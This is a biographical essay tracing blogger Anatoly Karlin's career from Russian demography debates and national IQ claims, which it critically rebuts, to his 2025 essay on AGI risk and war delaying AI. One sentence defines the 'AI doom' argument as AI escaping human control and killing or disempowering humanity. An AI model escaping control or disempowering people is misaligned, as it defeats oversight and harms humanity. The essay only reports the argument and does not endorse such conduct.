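# Anatoly Karlin: a blogger's career from Russian demography to artificial intelligence

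## The early blogs and the argument over Russia's population, 2008 to 2014

Anatoly Karlin is a Russian-American blogger who has written since 2008 about Russia, population, intelligence testing and the future of technology. He began with his own blogs, Da Russophile and then Sublime Oblivion, and by January 2015 was writing for The Unz Review, an American opinion site. He broke with Russian nationalism after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. His later outlets are a Substack newsletter and the X account @powerfultakes.

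Karlin's early writing dealt with births and deaths in Russia, but his later work uses some terms that need defining. Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities and traits, chiefly through tests such as IQ tests. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend life and raise human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The AI doom argument is that AI more capable than people would probably escape control and kill or disempower humanity.

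### The Russia watchers

In the 2000s a loose circle of students, expatriates and amateurs kept English-language blogs about Russia. Global Voices (2006), a site that collects and translates citizen media, listed Moscow photo diaries alongside blogs on Russian literature and linguistics. Other blogs became political. Sean Guillory, a historian of the Soviet youth league, started his in 2004 to keep his family posted on a research trip but was soon writing about the Kremlin, as he recalled in Siberian Light's interview *Sean Guillory*. He said the field was split between "Russophiles", who played down Russia's problems by pointing to similar ones in the West, and "Russophobes", who treated authoritarian rule as something close to innate in Russian culture. He rejected both positions. In *The Sunday Salute* (2008), La Russophobe, the best-known blog on the hostile side, reprinted a Moscow Times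 article that had called it "notorious". Kimer (2009), in *Interview with a Russophile*, guessed that only 20 or 30 people followed these quarrels closely.

Da Russophile was friendly to Russia, as its name suggests, and Karlin criticized Western coverage of the country. In comments under Fabius Maximus' *Reading recommendations* (2009), a post on an American geopolitics blog, he objected to the "dark" picture of Russian demography in the Western media and listed "the impending collapse of Russia" among the stock themes of conservative commentary. By July 2009 he was writing under the title Sublime Oblivion. One post there tried to sort bloggers and analysts by their attitude to Russia. Global Voices (2009) found it thoughtful but possibly better at raising questions than answering them.

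The new title dropped the word "Russophile", but Karlin still applied it to himself. When Siberian Light interviewed him in December 2009, Global Voices introduced him as "formerly of Da Russophile". Kimer, whose own blog often disagreed with him, called him "a proudly self-described Russophile" and added that the word need not mean a supporter of Putin. Global Voices' *Russia* recorded that Karlin took over the Siberian Light interview series in July 2010, when he interviewed the blogger behind A Good Treaty, another Russia blog. The following month, Khokhlova (2010) linked to his conversation with Peter Lavelle of the state broadcaster RT.

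### The case for a recovery

The belief that Russia was dying out had respectable sources. Deaths had outnumbered births since 1992. *A New Stage of Russian Demographic Development*, the opening chapter of a UN Development Programme report, put the resulting loss at 12.3 million people over sixteen years. Immigration had offset 5.7 million of that loss, but the population had still fallen from 148.6 million in 1993 to 142 million in 2008. According to a summary reproduced in Demography Matters' *The UNDP on Russia's demographic crisis* (2009), the population would "almost certainly" be below 140 million by 2025 and could be as low as 128 million. The Barents Observer's *Demography challenges development* gave a range of 125 to 135 million for the same year and a possible fall to 100 million by 2050.

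Nicholas Eberstadt, an American political economist, drew a darker conclusion in "Drunken Nation", a spring 2009 article. He wrote that a 20-year-old Swiss man had about an 87 per cent chance of reaching 65, while a Russian man of the same age had less than an even chance. People who expect short lives have less reason to invest in long training, so Eberstadt thought the health crisis could erode Russia's skills, its economy and eventually its power.

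Much of the dispute depends on the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population level without migration. It has to be slightly above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. If the rate stays at 1.4, each generation is 1.4 ÷ 2.1, or about two thirds, the size of the last, so 900 women would have about 600 daughters and 400 granddaughters. Karlin used a refined version of this ratio in his essay "Rite of Spring", quoted in Lutherans and Contraception's *Rite of Spring* (2009). His "net female reproduction coefficient" counts only girls and allows for female deaths, so a value of 1 means exact replacement. He put Russia at 0.67, almost exactly the ratio in the example. That was higher than in 2005 and better than most of east-central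 Europe, but well below France or Scandinavia.

The number of births in a year depends on how many women are of childbearing age as well as on the fertility rate. In 2009 Russia had an unusually large number of women in their twenties, born during a baby boom in the 1980s, but the generation born in the 1990s was very small. Births could therefore rise for a while even with fertility below replacement level, and could fall later even if fertility rose.

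Karlin explained his optimism in the comments at Fabius Maximus, after a reader cited "Rite of Spring" as a rebuttal of Eberstadt. He argued that fertility had been artificially low since the early 1990s because of "transition shock", the upheaval that followed the end of the Soviet system. As the shock passed, fertility was likely to climb back to near-replacement levels, "like in Canada or Scandinavia". The male death rate was alarming, he said, but it hardly affected the number of future mothers, because the excess deaths fell mostly on men in their forties and older, child mortality was low, and the ratio of boys to girls at birth was normal. The decline in numbers would have come anyway, and early male deaths only brought it forward by a decade or two.

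He also denied that demography would determine Russia's economic future. He argued that growth in output per worker could outweigh a shrinking workforce, and that enrolment in higher education of more than 70 per cent suggested Russians had not given up on training.

The blog's host was unimpressed, replying that experts' forecasts differ widely even two years ahead, and that Karlin used words like "refute" too freely about events decades away. Eberstadt had written that short lives *can* shift the incentives to study, and it seems fair to say that present enrolment figures do not disprove this. Karlin had the stronger argument on births, since the size of the next generation depends on women surviving and having children, and Russian women mostly did survive. His forecast of a rebound was weaker, because he gave no date for it and named two models with different fertility rates, Canada at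 about 1.7 and Sweden at about 1.9 at the time.

### The forecast of 2011

In June 2011, Karlin objected in the comments to Global Voices' *Russia* (2011), which had described one of his posts as being about "continuing demographic decline". He wrote that the population had been shrinking by 750,000 a year in the early 2000s but was now roughly flat. The loss of about 50,000 in 2010 was close to the 45,000 or so extra deaths from that summer's heatwave. He predicted that, barring another such summer, Russia would "most likely eke out a small population growth in 2011". He also recalled that the consensus in 2008 had been a fall below 130 million by 2025. International institutions, he said, were now starting to forecast little or no decline by that date, as he and Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency, had done since 2008.

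The short-range forecast was right. Rosstat's population total rose by about 190,000 in 2011, to 143.1 million. The growth came entirely from immigration, because deaths still exceeded births. Krainova's *Population Declines for 20th Straight Year* (2013) reported that the gap in 2012 was 2,573, 51 times smaller than the year before, which implies a gap of about 131,000 in 2011. In 2013 births finally exceeded deaths, by almost 23,000, according to TASS's *Russian PM attributes 2013 population growth to lower mortality rate* (2014).

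Observers disagreed about why births had come to exceed deaths. Dmitry Medvedev, the prime minister, credited falling mortality. Goble (2014), in *Russia Dying Off in the Center*, attributed the surplus less to rising birth rates than to a temporarily large number of young women. Neither explanation covers the whole recovery. Between 2006 and 2013 annual births rose from about 1.48 million to 1.90 million while deaths fell from about 2.17 million to 1.87 million, so births account for roughly three fifths of the change. Births rose mainly because women were having more children, as Karlin had predicted. The fertility rate, which adjusts for the number of women, rose 30 per cent, from 1.3 in 2006 to 1.69 in 2012, nearly the same as the rise in births. Goble's point is better read as one about the future, because at the same birth rates a smaller generation of women would not have had enough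 babies to offset the deaths.

### The quarrel over emigration

Because growth depended on migration, emigration became a contentious subject. Oliphant (2011) reported that in January 2011 the political commentator Dmitry Oreshkin had written of a sixth great wave of emigration since 1917. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, presented his article alongside a figure from Sergei Stepashin, head of Russia's Audit Chamber, of about 1.25 million permanent departures in "the last several years". A July 2011 Global Voices notice, *Russia*, summarised Karlin's view that a "second wave" of emigration was a Russophobic myth. He continued the theme by translating a post by the Russian writer Nikolai Starikov on "how liberal myths are created".

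The official count supported Karlin. *Russian Emigration at the Turn of the 21st Century*, by Vorobyeva, Aleshkovski and Grebenyuk, lists 145,720 registered emigrants in 2000, 32,458 in 2009 and 36,774 in 2011. Its figures for 2002 to 2009 add up to about 523,000, well under half of Stepashin's number. But the register misses people because, as The Moscow Times (2011) pointed out, few who leave for long periods give up their citizenship. The demographer Mikhail Denisenko estimated that at least half a million people left in the same eight years. The newspaper also cited a Levada Center poll in which 22 per cent of Russians said they wanted to move abroad for good, up from 13 per cent in 2009, though the poll did not measure how many left. Registered departures rose to 122,751 in 2012 and 310,496 in 2014, but Rosstat had changed its rules in 2011 and now counted many foreign workers as emigrants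 when their registration ran out, so the rise does little to support Oreshkin. The evidence suggests that the public was discontented and that an uncertain number of people left. It does not establish a mass exodus, but it does not show that the exodus was a myth either.

### After the peak

Sceptics had meanwhile been calculating how the 1990s generation would affect births. In The Moscow Times (2012) the analyst Yury Krupnov, citing official statistics, said that the number of women aged 20 to 30 would drop from 13 million to 7.5 million by 2025. For that age group to keep having as many babies, each woman would need to have about 73 per cent more. Krupnov expected the growth to last perhaps another year.

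The recovery lasted a little longer than that, and Karlin predicted its end too. In *Is Russia's Demographic Recovery at Risk of Reversal?*, Karlin (2015) wrote that a halt and "perhaps limited reversal" of the upward trend was "virtually inevitable" in the medium term, though he expected several factors to soften it. The fertility rate peaked that year at about 1.78. By 2017 deaths again outnumbered births, and in 2018 immigration stopped filling the gap, according to *Echoes Of War And Collapse* on Johnson's Russia List. There were 1.94 million births in 2015. Russian Life (2023) gives 1.604 million for 2018 and 1.398 million for 2021. In 2024 there were about 1.22 million, and the fertility rate was back to about 1.4.

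A drop of 37 per cent in nine years is hard to call limited. The shortage of young women explains only about half of it. The rest comes from a fall in the fertility rate, which damages Karlin's original argument. If low fertility had been caused by a passing shock, the recovery should have held afterwards. Instead the rate rose a little above Canada's old level, never reached Scandinavia's, and fell back to where it had been in 2007. Free Russia Foundation (2026) dates the downturn to around 2015 and connects it with Russia's growing isolation and the war against Ukraine that began in 2014. On that reading, a new shock cut the recovery short, and Karlin's mechanism might still be right. But fertility has also fallen in many countries that were not at war, so this can't fully explain the decline.

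His forecast for the total population has held up better. The Atlantic Council puts Russia's current population at 146 million, including somewhat more than two million people in annexed Crimea. Without Crimea, the total is still close to 144 million, slightly above the 2008 level and far above the 128 million given as a possibility in the UN report. Immigrants made up the difference, though in 2009 Karlin had expected rising fertility to make them less necessary. Frictions' *Stolen Future* warns that official Russian statistics are becoming increasingly incomplete, so the count also deserves less trust than it once did.

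## The Unz Review column and the break with Russian nationalism, 2015 to 2025

Karlin already had a column at The Unz Review when he forecast the end of Russia's recovery in 2015. Ron Unz, a Californian software entrepreneur, launched the site in November 2013 after falling out with The American Conservative, a magazine he had published. He advertised "controversial perspectives" that the American mainstream media left out. In 2017 the Associated Press called the site a hodgepodge of views from left and right. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by a conservative research group, says The Unz Review is notable for spreading antisemitism and conspiracy theories, and that its writers, including Unz, have denied the Holocaust. In 2018 the Anti-Defamation League said that Unz had embraced "hard core anti-Semitism".

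The site also published writers on human biodiversity, or HBD, a label used by people who believe that human groups differ genetically in intelligence and behaviour. Most specialists reject that claim as unsupported. The anthropologist Peter Frost announced his move to the site in *A new start* (2014) and hoped it would bring him closer to others working in that area. Razib Khan, a genetics blogger who later interviewed Karlin, wrote for the site until November 2016, when he announced his departure in *Endings & new beginnings*.

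Karlin's column, "The Russian Reaction", started in January 2015 and mainly covered politics and HBD. By 2021 it had about 1,700 posts, or roughly five a week. That October he announced on his personal site, akarlin.com, that he would stop contributing regularly, and expressed "respect and appreciation" for Unz. This was three years after the Anti-Defamation League's verdict and four months before the invasion that changed his politics.

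### The national IQ claims

Karlin had been writing about intelligence and national wealth since at least 2012. He outlined his argument in *Open Thread 15* around mid-2017, when a right-wing politics club in St Petersburg invited him to lecture on "HBD and its Role in the Alt Right". He started from the "largely separate evolution" of what he presented as three great races over some 50,000 years. He then defended the validity of IQ tests and their importance for how individuals fare in life and for differences in income per head between countries. He ended with policies for Russia, including immigration rules, "positive eugenics" (encouraging people with supposedly desirable genes to have more children) and the genetic enhancement of IQ.

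Some of this is mainstream psychology. Within one country, IQ scores predict school results and, less strongly, performance at work. Comparing countries is much harder because it requires representative samples from each country and tests that measure the same thing in all of them.

The national figures in this debate came chiefly from the British psychologist Richard Lynn. He looked for published studies in which some group in a country had taken an IQ test. He then set the British average at 100 and adjusted the scores for the age of the test. *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, his 2002 book with the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81. Lynn and Vanhanen estimated the other 104 figures from those of neighbouring or similar countries.

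Estimates of average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa depend heavily on the choice of samples. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average below 70. In 2010 the Dutch psychologists Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas reviewed the published studies with explicit rules for including them and arrived at about 82. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, a mean of 70 would place half the population below 70, the traditional threshold for intellectual disability, while a mean of 82 would place about a fifth there. Lynn's figure is very hard to reconcile with how people in these countries live and work, and even the higher one probably reflects schooling, health and unfamiliarity with such tests as well as reasoning ability.

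Lynn and his colleague Gerhard Meisenberg replied that the higher figure relied on unrepresentative, elite samples. The concern was reasonable, since children in school can be better off than children outside it. Wicherts and his colleagues therefore had independent raters judge each sample by objective features, such as whether it was drawn at random. Lynn and Meisenberg's judgements of which samples were representative matched none of these features, but they did match the scores, with the two tending to leave out samples that averaged above 75. If a reviewer rejects samples partly because they score too high, the low average that remains is not evidence of a low average in the population.

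Critics remained dissatisfied with later versions of the database. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use it. The same year, Cory Clark and her colleagues withdrew a paper from *Psychological Science* because of problems with its national IQ data. In a 2022 paper, the demographer Rebecca Sear examined the database's samples and found that the figure for Angola was based on 19 people and the one for Eritrea on children in orphanages.

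Defenders of the estimates can point out that international school tests, which use large and carefully drawn samples, also find wide gaps between countries and broadly agree with the estimates. This is a fair point about tested skills, but it does not explain why those skills differ, and Karlin's argument depended on the cause.

### From scores to causes

Karlin argued in his outline that average IQ drives national income and that the exceptions, countries made poorer by a communist past or richer by oil, "prove the rule". The communist explanation is plausible, since central planning did hold back countries with well-educated populations. But if a political system can keep incomes far below what test scores would predict, war, colonial rule and bad government can do the same elsewhere. Wealth also affects scores, through nutrition, disease and years of schooling. A correlation between average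 IQ and income cannot separate these influences.

During the twentieth century, IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade, or 15 points in fifty years, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Genes cannot change nearly so fast, so changes in living conditions alone can produce differences as large as many of those between countries today. In his talk, Karlin discussed the effect in terms of whether immigrants' scores would converge with those of the host population. The history of the effect gives some reason to expect that they could, though how far and how soon would depend on the conditions in which immigrants' children grow up.

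Differences between individuals in the same country are partly heritable, but this does not show that differences between countries are genetic. The biologist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with a handful of mixed seed divided between rich and poor soil. Within each plot, genes may account for all the variation in height because every plant has the same soil, but the difference between the plots' averages is entirely due to the soil. To show that genes cause a gap between two populations, a researcher would need evidence that separates ancestry from environment, which national averages do not provide.

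The division into three races is also a poor starting point. Some African populations began to diverge from one another long before 50,000 years ago, and later migrations repeatedly mixed the peoples of Europe and Asia. A reader of *Open Thread 15* objected that most of the Indian subcontinent did not fit Karlin's scheme, and that modern Europeans descend from groups that merged within the past 10,000 years. A reply, evidently by Karlin since its writer mentions having had an hour to present "my ideas", conceded that the details were important but thought them of little relevance to Russian policy. But the outline included immigration policy, so it matters whether the groups it ranked are real biological units.

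Karlin also published academic papers on the subject. In 2020 he and Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish independent researcher, argued in *Mankind Quarterly* that national intelligence explains a country's well-being better than traits such as patience do. Lynn had long helped run the journal, which historians of psychology generally regard as an outlet for scientific racism. Another of Karlin's papers appeared in *Psych*, a journal from MDPI, a publisher whose peer review standards are disputed. These papers presented his views more formally, but any study that uses national IQ estimates inherits their faults.

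### Russian nationalism and the alt-right

The alt-right was a loose, mostly online far-right movement of the mid-2010s, built around white identity politics. Its best-known American spokesman was Richard Spencer. In May 2016 Karlin joined Spencer at a rally at the University of California, Berkeley, where Karlin had studied. RationalWiki's *Anatoly Karlin*, a page openly hostile to him, quotes him as saying he did not "strictly" consider himself alt-right but supported "about 70%" of its positions. He called himself a Russian nationalist. The page also quotes two of his political goals, ending mass immigration from Central Asia and ending prosecutions for hate speech.

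He wanted the two movements to know each other better. In *Open Thread 15* he wrote of a "wider meta-goal" of converting Russian nationalists to HBD, and he was delighted with the young people who came to the lecture. They asked how researchers calculate national IQs and had avoided what he saw as the obsessions of an older generation, such as Eurasianism (the doctrine that Russia is a civilization apart from Europe), "geopolitics" and extreme Orthodoxy. He mentioned the Russian Imperial Movement as a harder-line group in the city. Its volunteers had fought in the Donbas, and the United States designated it a terrorist organization in 2020.

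Outside observers gave little weight to Karlin's refusal of the alt-right label. RationalWiki cites Polygraph.info, a fact-checking site funded by the American government, as calling him a "Russian white nationalist blogger", and the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, as calling him an "anti-Semitic blogger". John Jackson and Andrew Winston, writing in the *Review of General Psychology* in 2021, described him as a promoter of antisemitic conspiracy theories and an associate of Spencer. Karlin rejected the term white nationalist. The ideas he took to St Petersburg were nevertheless the alt-right's racial ones, which critics objected to most. His remaining disagreements with the movement were on other matters, as an ally's can be, and a Russian nationalist does have different aims from an American one.

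### The invasion and the change of mind

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Karlin was living in Moscow and writing a Substack newsletter called Powerful Takes. Khan (2025), introducing a podcast interview with Karlin released on 8 January 2025, wrote that he "joined a chorus of Russian warbloggers cheering on the inevitable conquest". The Spectator, a British magazine, had Karlin on a podcast to discuss how much support Russia's anti-war protests had and the United States' role in "inciting nationalism in Ukraine".

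The conquest Karlin expected did not happen. Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks, and in November 2022 they gave up Kherson, the only regional capital they had captured since the invasion began. The fighting was still going on in January 2026, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *A grave miscalculation* (2026) called it a "catastrophic four-year-old war". Khan records Karlin's confidence in the outcome but no timetable.

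He changed his mind at some point in the following two years. Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, interviewed him in January 2024, and in his notes to Hanania and Karlin's *Embracing It/It Identity* (2024) dated Karlin's embrace of Russian nationalism to "as recently as early 2022". By the time of the interview, Karlin had published a series of essays on his change of views, including "The Z of History", named after the letter that became a symbol of support for the war. Hanania's views had also changed. In 2023 HuffPost revealed that he had written for white nationalist sites under a pseudonym more than a decade earlier, and he disowned that work.

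In his notes, Hanania attributes his and Karlin's disillusionment with the right to its hostility to vaccines, opposition to biotechnology, taste for conspiracy theories and the "overall stupidity" behind all three. Both men had also come to accept that the Western establishment was right about open institutions and the superiority of democracy. Khan adds another reason, that Karlin came to see Putin's decision to invade Ukraine and stand against the West as folly.

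The first group of reasons has little to do with Ukraine but fits Karlin's older commitments well. A transhumanist wants medicine and biotechnology to advance quickly, and during the pandemic much of the right turned against both. The failure of the war then weakened the other half of his position, the hope that a nationalist Russia could be a successful alternative to the West. Both accounts come from interviewers who liked the result, and Hanania thought it reflected well on Karlin's "honesty and character". A less friendly reader might note that he stopped supporting the war only after it started to go wrong. That would not make his new view mistaken, but changing a belief because a prediction failed is different from concluding that the invasion would have been wrong even if it had succeeded.

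Karlin, who had begun his career by attacking unfavourable Western coverage of Russia, largely reversed his views on the country. Hanania remarked that Karlin's opinion of its leaders had converged with those of Masha Gessen and Julia Ioffe, two Russian-born American journalists who are prominent critics of Putin. Karlin now wanted Russia to embrace LGBT people to align itself with the West, weeks after its Supreme Court had banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist. The episode's title refers to his public decision to identify as "it/it". Hanania asked how much of this was trolling and reported that the answer appeared to be "not all that much".

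### Elite Human Capital

The new position took its name from Elite Human Capital (EHC), Hanania's term for an educated elite that cares about ideas. Hanania summarized the theory in *The Origins of Elite Human Capital Institutions and Communities*, writing that smart and idealistic people start to form truth-seeking institutions once a society reaches a certain level of economic and technological development. He regards this as a natural outcome that authoritarians try to resist. The theory gives people on the right who value intelligence a reason to side with universities, newspapers and scientific bodies, even though most people who work in them are liberals.

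Karlin adopted the term, and by January 2025 his Substack was called Elite Human Capital. Khan reported in *Anatoly Karlin* that Karlin had endorsed Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in the 2024 presidential election and now aligned himself firmly with American cultural and technological progressivism. He had supported Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020. In Khan's view, Karlin had arguably gone further than Hanania in endorsing an American-led world order, a position he would once have dismissed as "globalism". Khan also mentioned that Karlin had lost some friends and made new ones as a result of his conversion.

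Hanania himself had reservations. He thought the mainstream left had done very badly in the pandemic and that American conservatism had redeeming features, probably because the country's founders drew on Enlightenment values. The first reservation is a problem for the theory as well as for Karlin's politics. If educated elites can go badly wrong on something as important as a pandemic, their education and idealism are not enough to make their institutions reliable. Those institutions also need ways to find and correct mistakes, which a society could improve without giving more authority to any particular kind of person.

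Russia is another hard case for Hanania's theory. In 2009 Karlin himself cited the country's very high enrolment in higher education as a sign of strength, yet it became more authoritarian as it grew richer. The theory can explain this as authoritarian pushback, but unless it specifies when pushback will win, it can fit almost any outcome, much as Karlin's list of exceptions had protected the link between IQ and national wealth.

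Karlin kept using the vocabulary after he renamed the newsletter Anatoly Karlin's Blog, at karlin.blog. Reletter's *Anatoly Karlin's Blog* lists a 2025 post headed "EHC Victory in Romania", on the presidential election in which the pro-European Nicușor Dan beat the nationalist George Simion. On X, Karlin posted as @akarlin88 as late as 2020 and later took the name @powerfultakes, which matches the newsletter's first title.

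Karlin gave up Russian nationalism, his support for the war and his alliance with the Western right. Khan found him still "fundamentally committed" to transhumanism, including the fight against ageing. Neither Khan nor Hanania lists the claims about race and national IQ among the views he dropped, and he certainly remained interested in raising intelligence. In St Petersburg, he had proposed genetic enhancement as one of his policies for Russia, and his author line on the later newsletter reads, "I want to accelerate human intelligence enhancement."

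## From theories of progress to writing on AI

Karlin wants to speed up the enhancement of human intelligence because of his view of where progress comes from. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), a Substack essay that he also posted to the forum LessWrong on 21 May 2025, he raised the possibility that the world's "human capital stock has already peaked". He thought that if so, a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population might end nearly all further progress. Human capital usually means skills and education, but Karlin also includes inherited ability, since he expected the centuries after such a disaster to be "dysgenic", meaning that people with genes for lower intelligence would have more children than others.

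### Ability and the pace of discovery

The fear makes sense if, roughly, people make the easy discoveries first, so that later ones demand more effort or talent, and if how fast a civilization advances depends on how many people are able enough to work at the frontier. In that case, if their number fell while the problems got harder, progress would slow and might stop, unless machines or enhanced people took over.

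Discoveries do seem to be getting harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The number of very able people is also sensitive to the average. On a bell curve with a mean of 100 and the usual standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 per cent of people score above 130. If the mean drops to 95, only about 1.0 per cent do. A five-point drop therefore removes more than half of the group, and the population would have to be about 2.3 times as large to make up for it.

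Population grew by far more than that over the past two centuries. Scientific American's *Are Malthus's Predicted 1798 Food Shortages Coming True?* puts the increase at about eightfold, from 800 million to 6.7 billion, and mentions economists who think the matching increase in the number of geniuses was a major cause of rising living standards. World population will not grow eightfold again soon, so a falling average would matter more in the future.

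It would have to fall a long way, though, and the evidence suggests that any genetic decline is slow. In 2017 a team led by Augustine Kong studied about 130,000 Icelanders and found that gene variants associated with longer education were becoming slightly rarer. The team estimated that this lowered IQ by about 0.04 points a decade through the variants it could measure, and perhaps 0.3 points through all the relevant ones. At the higher rate, a drop of five points would take about 170 years. Measured scores rose ten times as fast during the twentieth century. They have since fallen in some rich countries, but in 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found both the rise and the decline among brothers within Norwegian families. Differences in family size cannot explain a difference between brothers, so the cause in Norway was environmental.

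Societies also waste much of the ability they have. The economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and their colleagues found that American children from rich families were far more likely to become inventors than poorer children with the same maths scores. They estimated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poor families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. That gain would more than cancel a five-point fall in the average. The number of people able to do research sets an upper limit on progress, but schools, funding and institutions determine how close a country comes to that limit.

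AI could remove the limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of runaway machine intelligence rest on growth assumptions with too little support. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. This is a problem for Karlin, whose worry about stagnation depends on the same premise. If the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows self-improving machines, it should slow genetically enhanced scientists too.

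### The Age of Malthusian Industrialism

Karlin calls the long stagnation the Age of Malthusian Industrialism. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in 1798 that population multiplies while the food supply grows only by fixed additions. In his illustration, population goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over a century while food goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. By the end of the century, food per person would be less than a third of its old level, so poverty would stop the growth long before then. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark describes nearly all societies before about 1800 in these terms, saying that births had to equal deaths in the long run.

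Industrial countries escaped the Malthusian trap because output grew faster than population and because richer people chose to have fewer children. In Karlin's scenario, innovation collapses and "natalism" brings back large families, so population grows to the limit of what an industrial economy can support. That limit would be far higher than in 1800, since people would keep the technology they already had, but most of them would be poor.

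Today's low birth rates do not rule this out. Suppose 1 per cent of a population doubles every generation and passes on its preference for large families, while the other 99 per cent shrinks by a third. The total population falls for four generations. In the fifth, the growing group becomes the majority, and by the seventh the population is larger than at the start. This assumes that the preference survives, which is doubtful. Children often leave such groups or have smaller families than their parents did, and if enough do, the group never becomes the majority.

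*On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), a post on ACOUP, a historian's blog, argues against Malthusian forecasts and predicts that population will peak near 10.5 billion, with enough food for that many. Estimates of the ultimate limit do little to settle the matter, since those the biologist Joel Cohen collected in 1995 ranged from under one billion people to over a thousand billion. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post listing ways out of the Malthusian trap, includes a political one, in which a world government imposes population control.

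Malthus saw no permanent way out, but Karlin expected innovation to start again eventually, through what he called "Clarkian selection for intelligence and thrift". Clark found in English wills from around 1600 that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. He suggested that the habits and perhaps the genes of the successful spread through the population and helped prepare it for the Industrial Revolution. But rich parents also pass on money, schooling and connections, so the wills do not show that genes mattered. Also, if nearly every society before 1800 was Malthusian and only one started an industrial revolution, Malthusian poverty can't be enough to cause one.

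### Survival as evidence

*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* applies this older thinking to AI. Its title refers to an idea from *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), in which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that people estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions from how often they have happened. A catastrophe that wiped out all observers would leave nobody to count it, so such events look rarer than they are. For example, if humans could evolve only after ten million years without a large impact, they would find no large impacts in that period, however likely impacts really were.

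Karlin applied the idea to the future. He assumed that AGI is close, that it is dangerous and that alignment, the task of giving it goals acceptable to people, is hard. He also assumed that people should expect to find themselves in a world that survives. Together, these assumptions imply that something may well delay AGI. He thought the most likely causes before the early 2030s were a war between the United States and China or an act of bioterrorism linked to AI.

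Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a disaster is 20 per cent, and that humanity survives AGI in 80 per cent of the worlds where the disaster delays it but in only 20 per cent of the others. Out of 100 worlds, humanity survives in 16 with the disaster and 16 without it. Someone who knew only that their world would survive should then put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent. If the delay did not affect survival, the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

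The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows that their world will survive. Karlin argued for survival using the strong self-sampling assumption, which says people should reason as if their present moment were a random draw from all the moments that observers ever experience. Philosophers have more often used this kind of sampling to argue the opposite, in what is known as the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if 200 billion people will ever live, but one in 200 if 20 trillion will. Finding oneself early in history is therefore evidence that history will be short.

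Karlin could avoid that result because he allowed for "ancestor-simulations", computer re-creations of the past by people or machines of the future. If one world survives and another does not, each still has only one original 2025, so a person living in that year cannot infer which world they are in from the survivors' billions of descendants. But if the survivors run nine simulations of 2025, ten of the eleven versions of that year belong to the surviving world. The optimism then depends on future beings running many such simulations and on the simulated people being conscious. Karlin conceded that nobody knows whether they would be.

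He also acknowledged a published critique of the idea by Jessica Taylor and said that the whole theory could be false. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks, even when applied to past catastrophes, its original use. On LessWrong, a commenter called Ape in the coat objected that a theory promising protection from extinction was magic under a new name. Another, avturchin, was more sympathetic but thought Karlin's delays were too short, because a few extra years add hardly any observers. On this reasoning, the delay would need to last about a thousand years.

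Ape in the coat's complaint is persuasive because Karlin found signs of the shadow in events with ordinary explanations, and a theory is very hard to test if any surprising event counts as support for it. For example, Karlin described Taiwan's rise as the centre of chipmaking as "perhaps programmed under the Anthropic Shadow" right after explaining it by low wages, careful workers and a minister who wanted American protection.

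### War and the date of AGI

The essay's geopolitical argument is independent of its anthropic theory and starts from the war in Ukraine, which Karlin had once supported. He now thought Russia had made a "sociological innovation" by showing that an ageing country could fight a long and bloody war if it paid poor, middle-aged men enough to enlist. He put Russian deaths at perhaps 250,000 and called the discovery Putin's "gift" to the world, since other governments could copy it. Ape in the coat replied that the method probably requires Russia's mixture of poverty, fear and apathy, which most developed countries lack.

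Karlin put the risk of a war between the United States and China by 2050 at between 10 and 50 per cent, not counting the effect of an AI race. He cited a betting market that gave a 12 per cent chance of China invading Taiwan before the end of 2025; no invasion occurred. He thought the race made war more likely, because a country losing it would be tempted to use sabotage or force. He had no sympathy for an American push for military superiority through AI, and called militarized AGI "recklessly insane".

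Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and Karlin expected one side or the other to destroy its factories in a war. He disagreed with those who argued that a war would speed up AI as the Second World War had sped up computing. The United States could afford the atomic bomb project, he argued, because its economy was three times the size of Germany's, whereas China's is about as large as America's. He also expected drones to use up the remaining chips, supply chains to break, researchers to lose the freedom to move between countries, and falling markets to leave laboratories short of money. He guessed that a conventional war would delay AI by perhaps five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

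Five years is plausible, but the argument for it is stronger for making new chips than for using existing ones. Data centres outside the war zone would still run, researchers could keep improving their methods, and a government that saw AI as decisive could take over civilian machines.

Karlin added the condition that the war would have to come before AI was doing much to speed up AI research. In May 2025 he wrote that no leading laboratory had "(probably)" reached that point, "but there can't be much time left". He did not commit to a year for AGI, though he used 2027 as an example.

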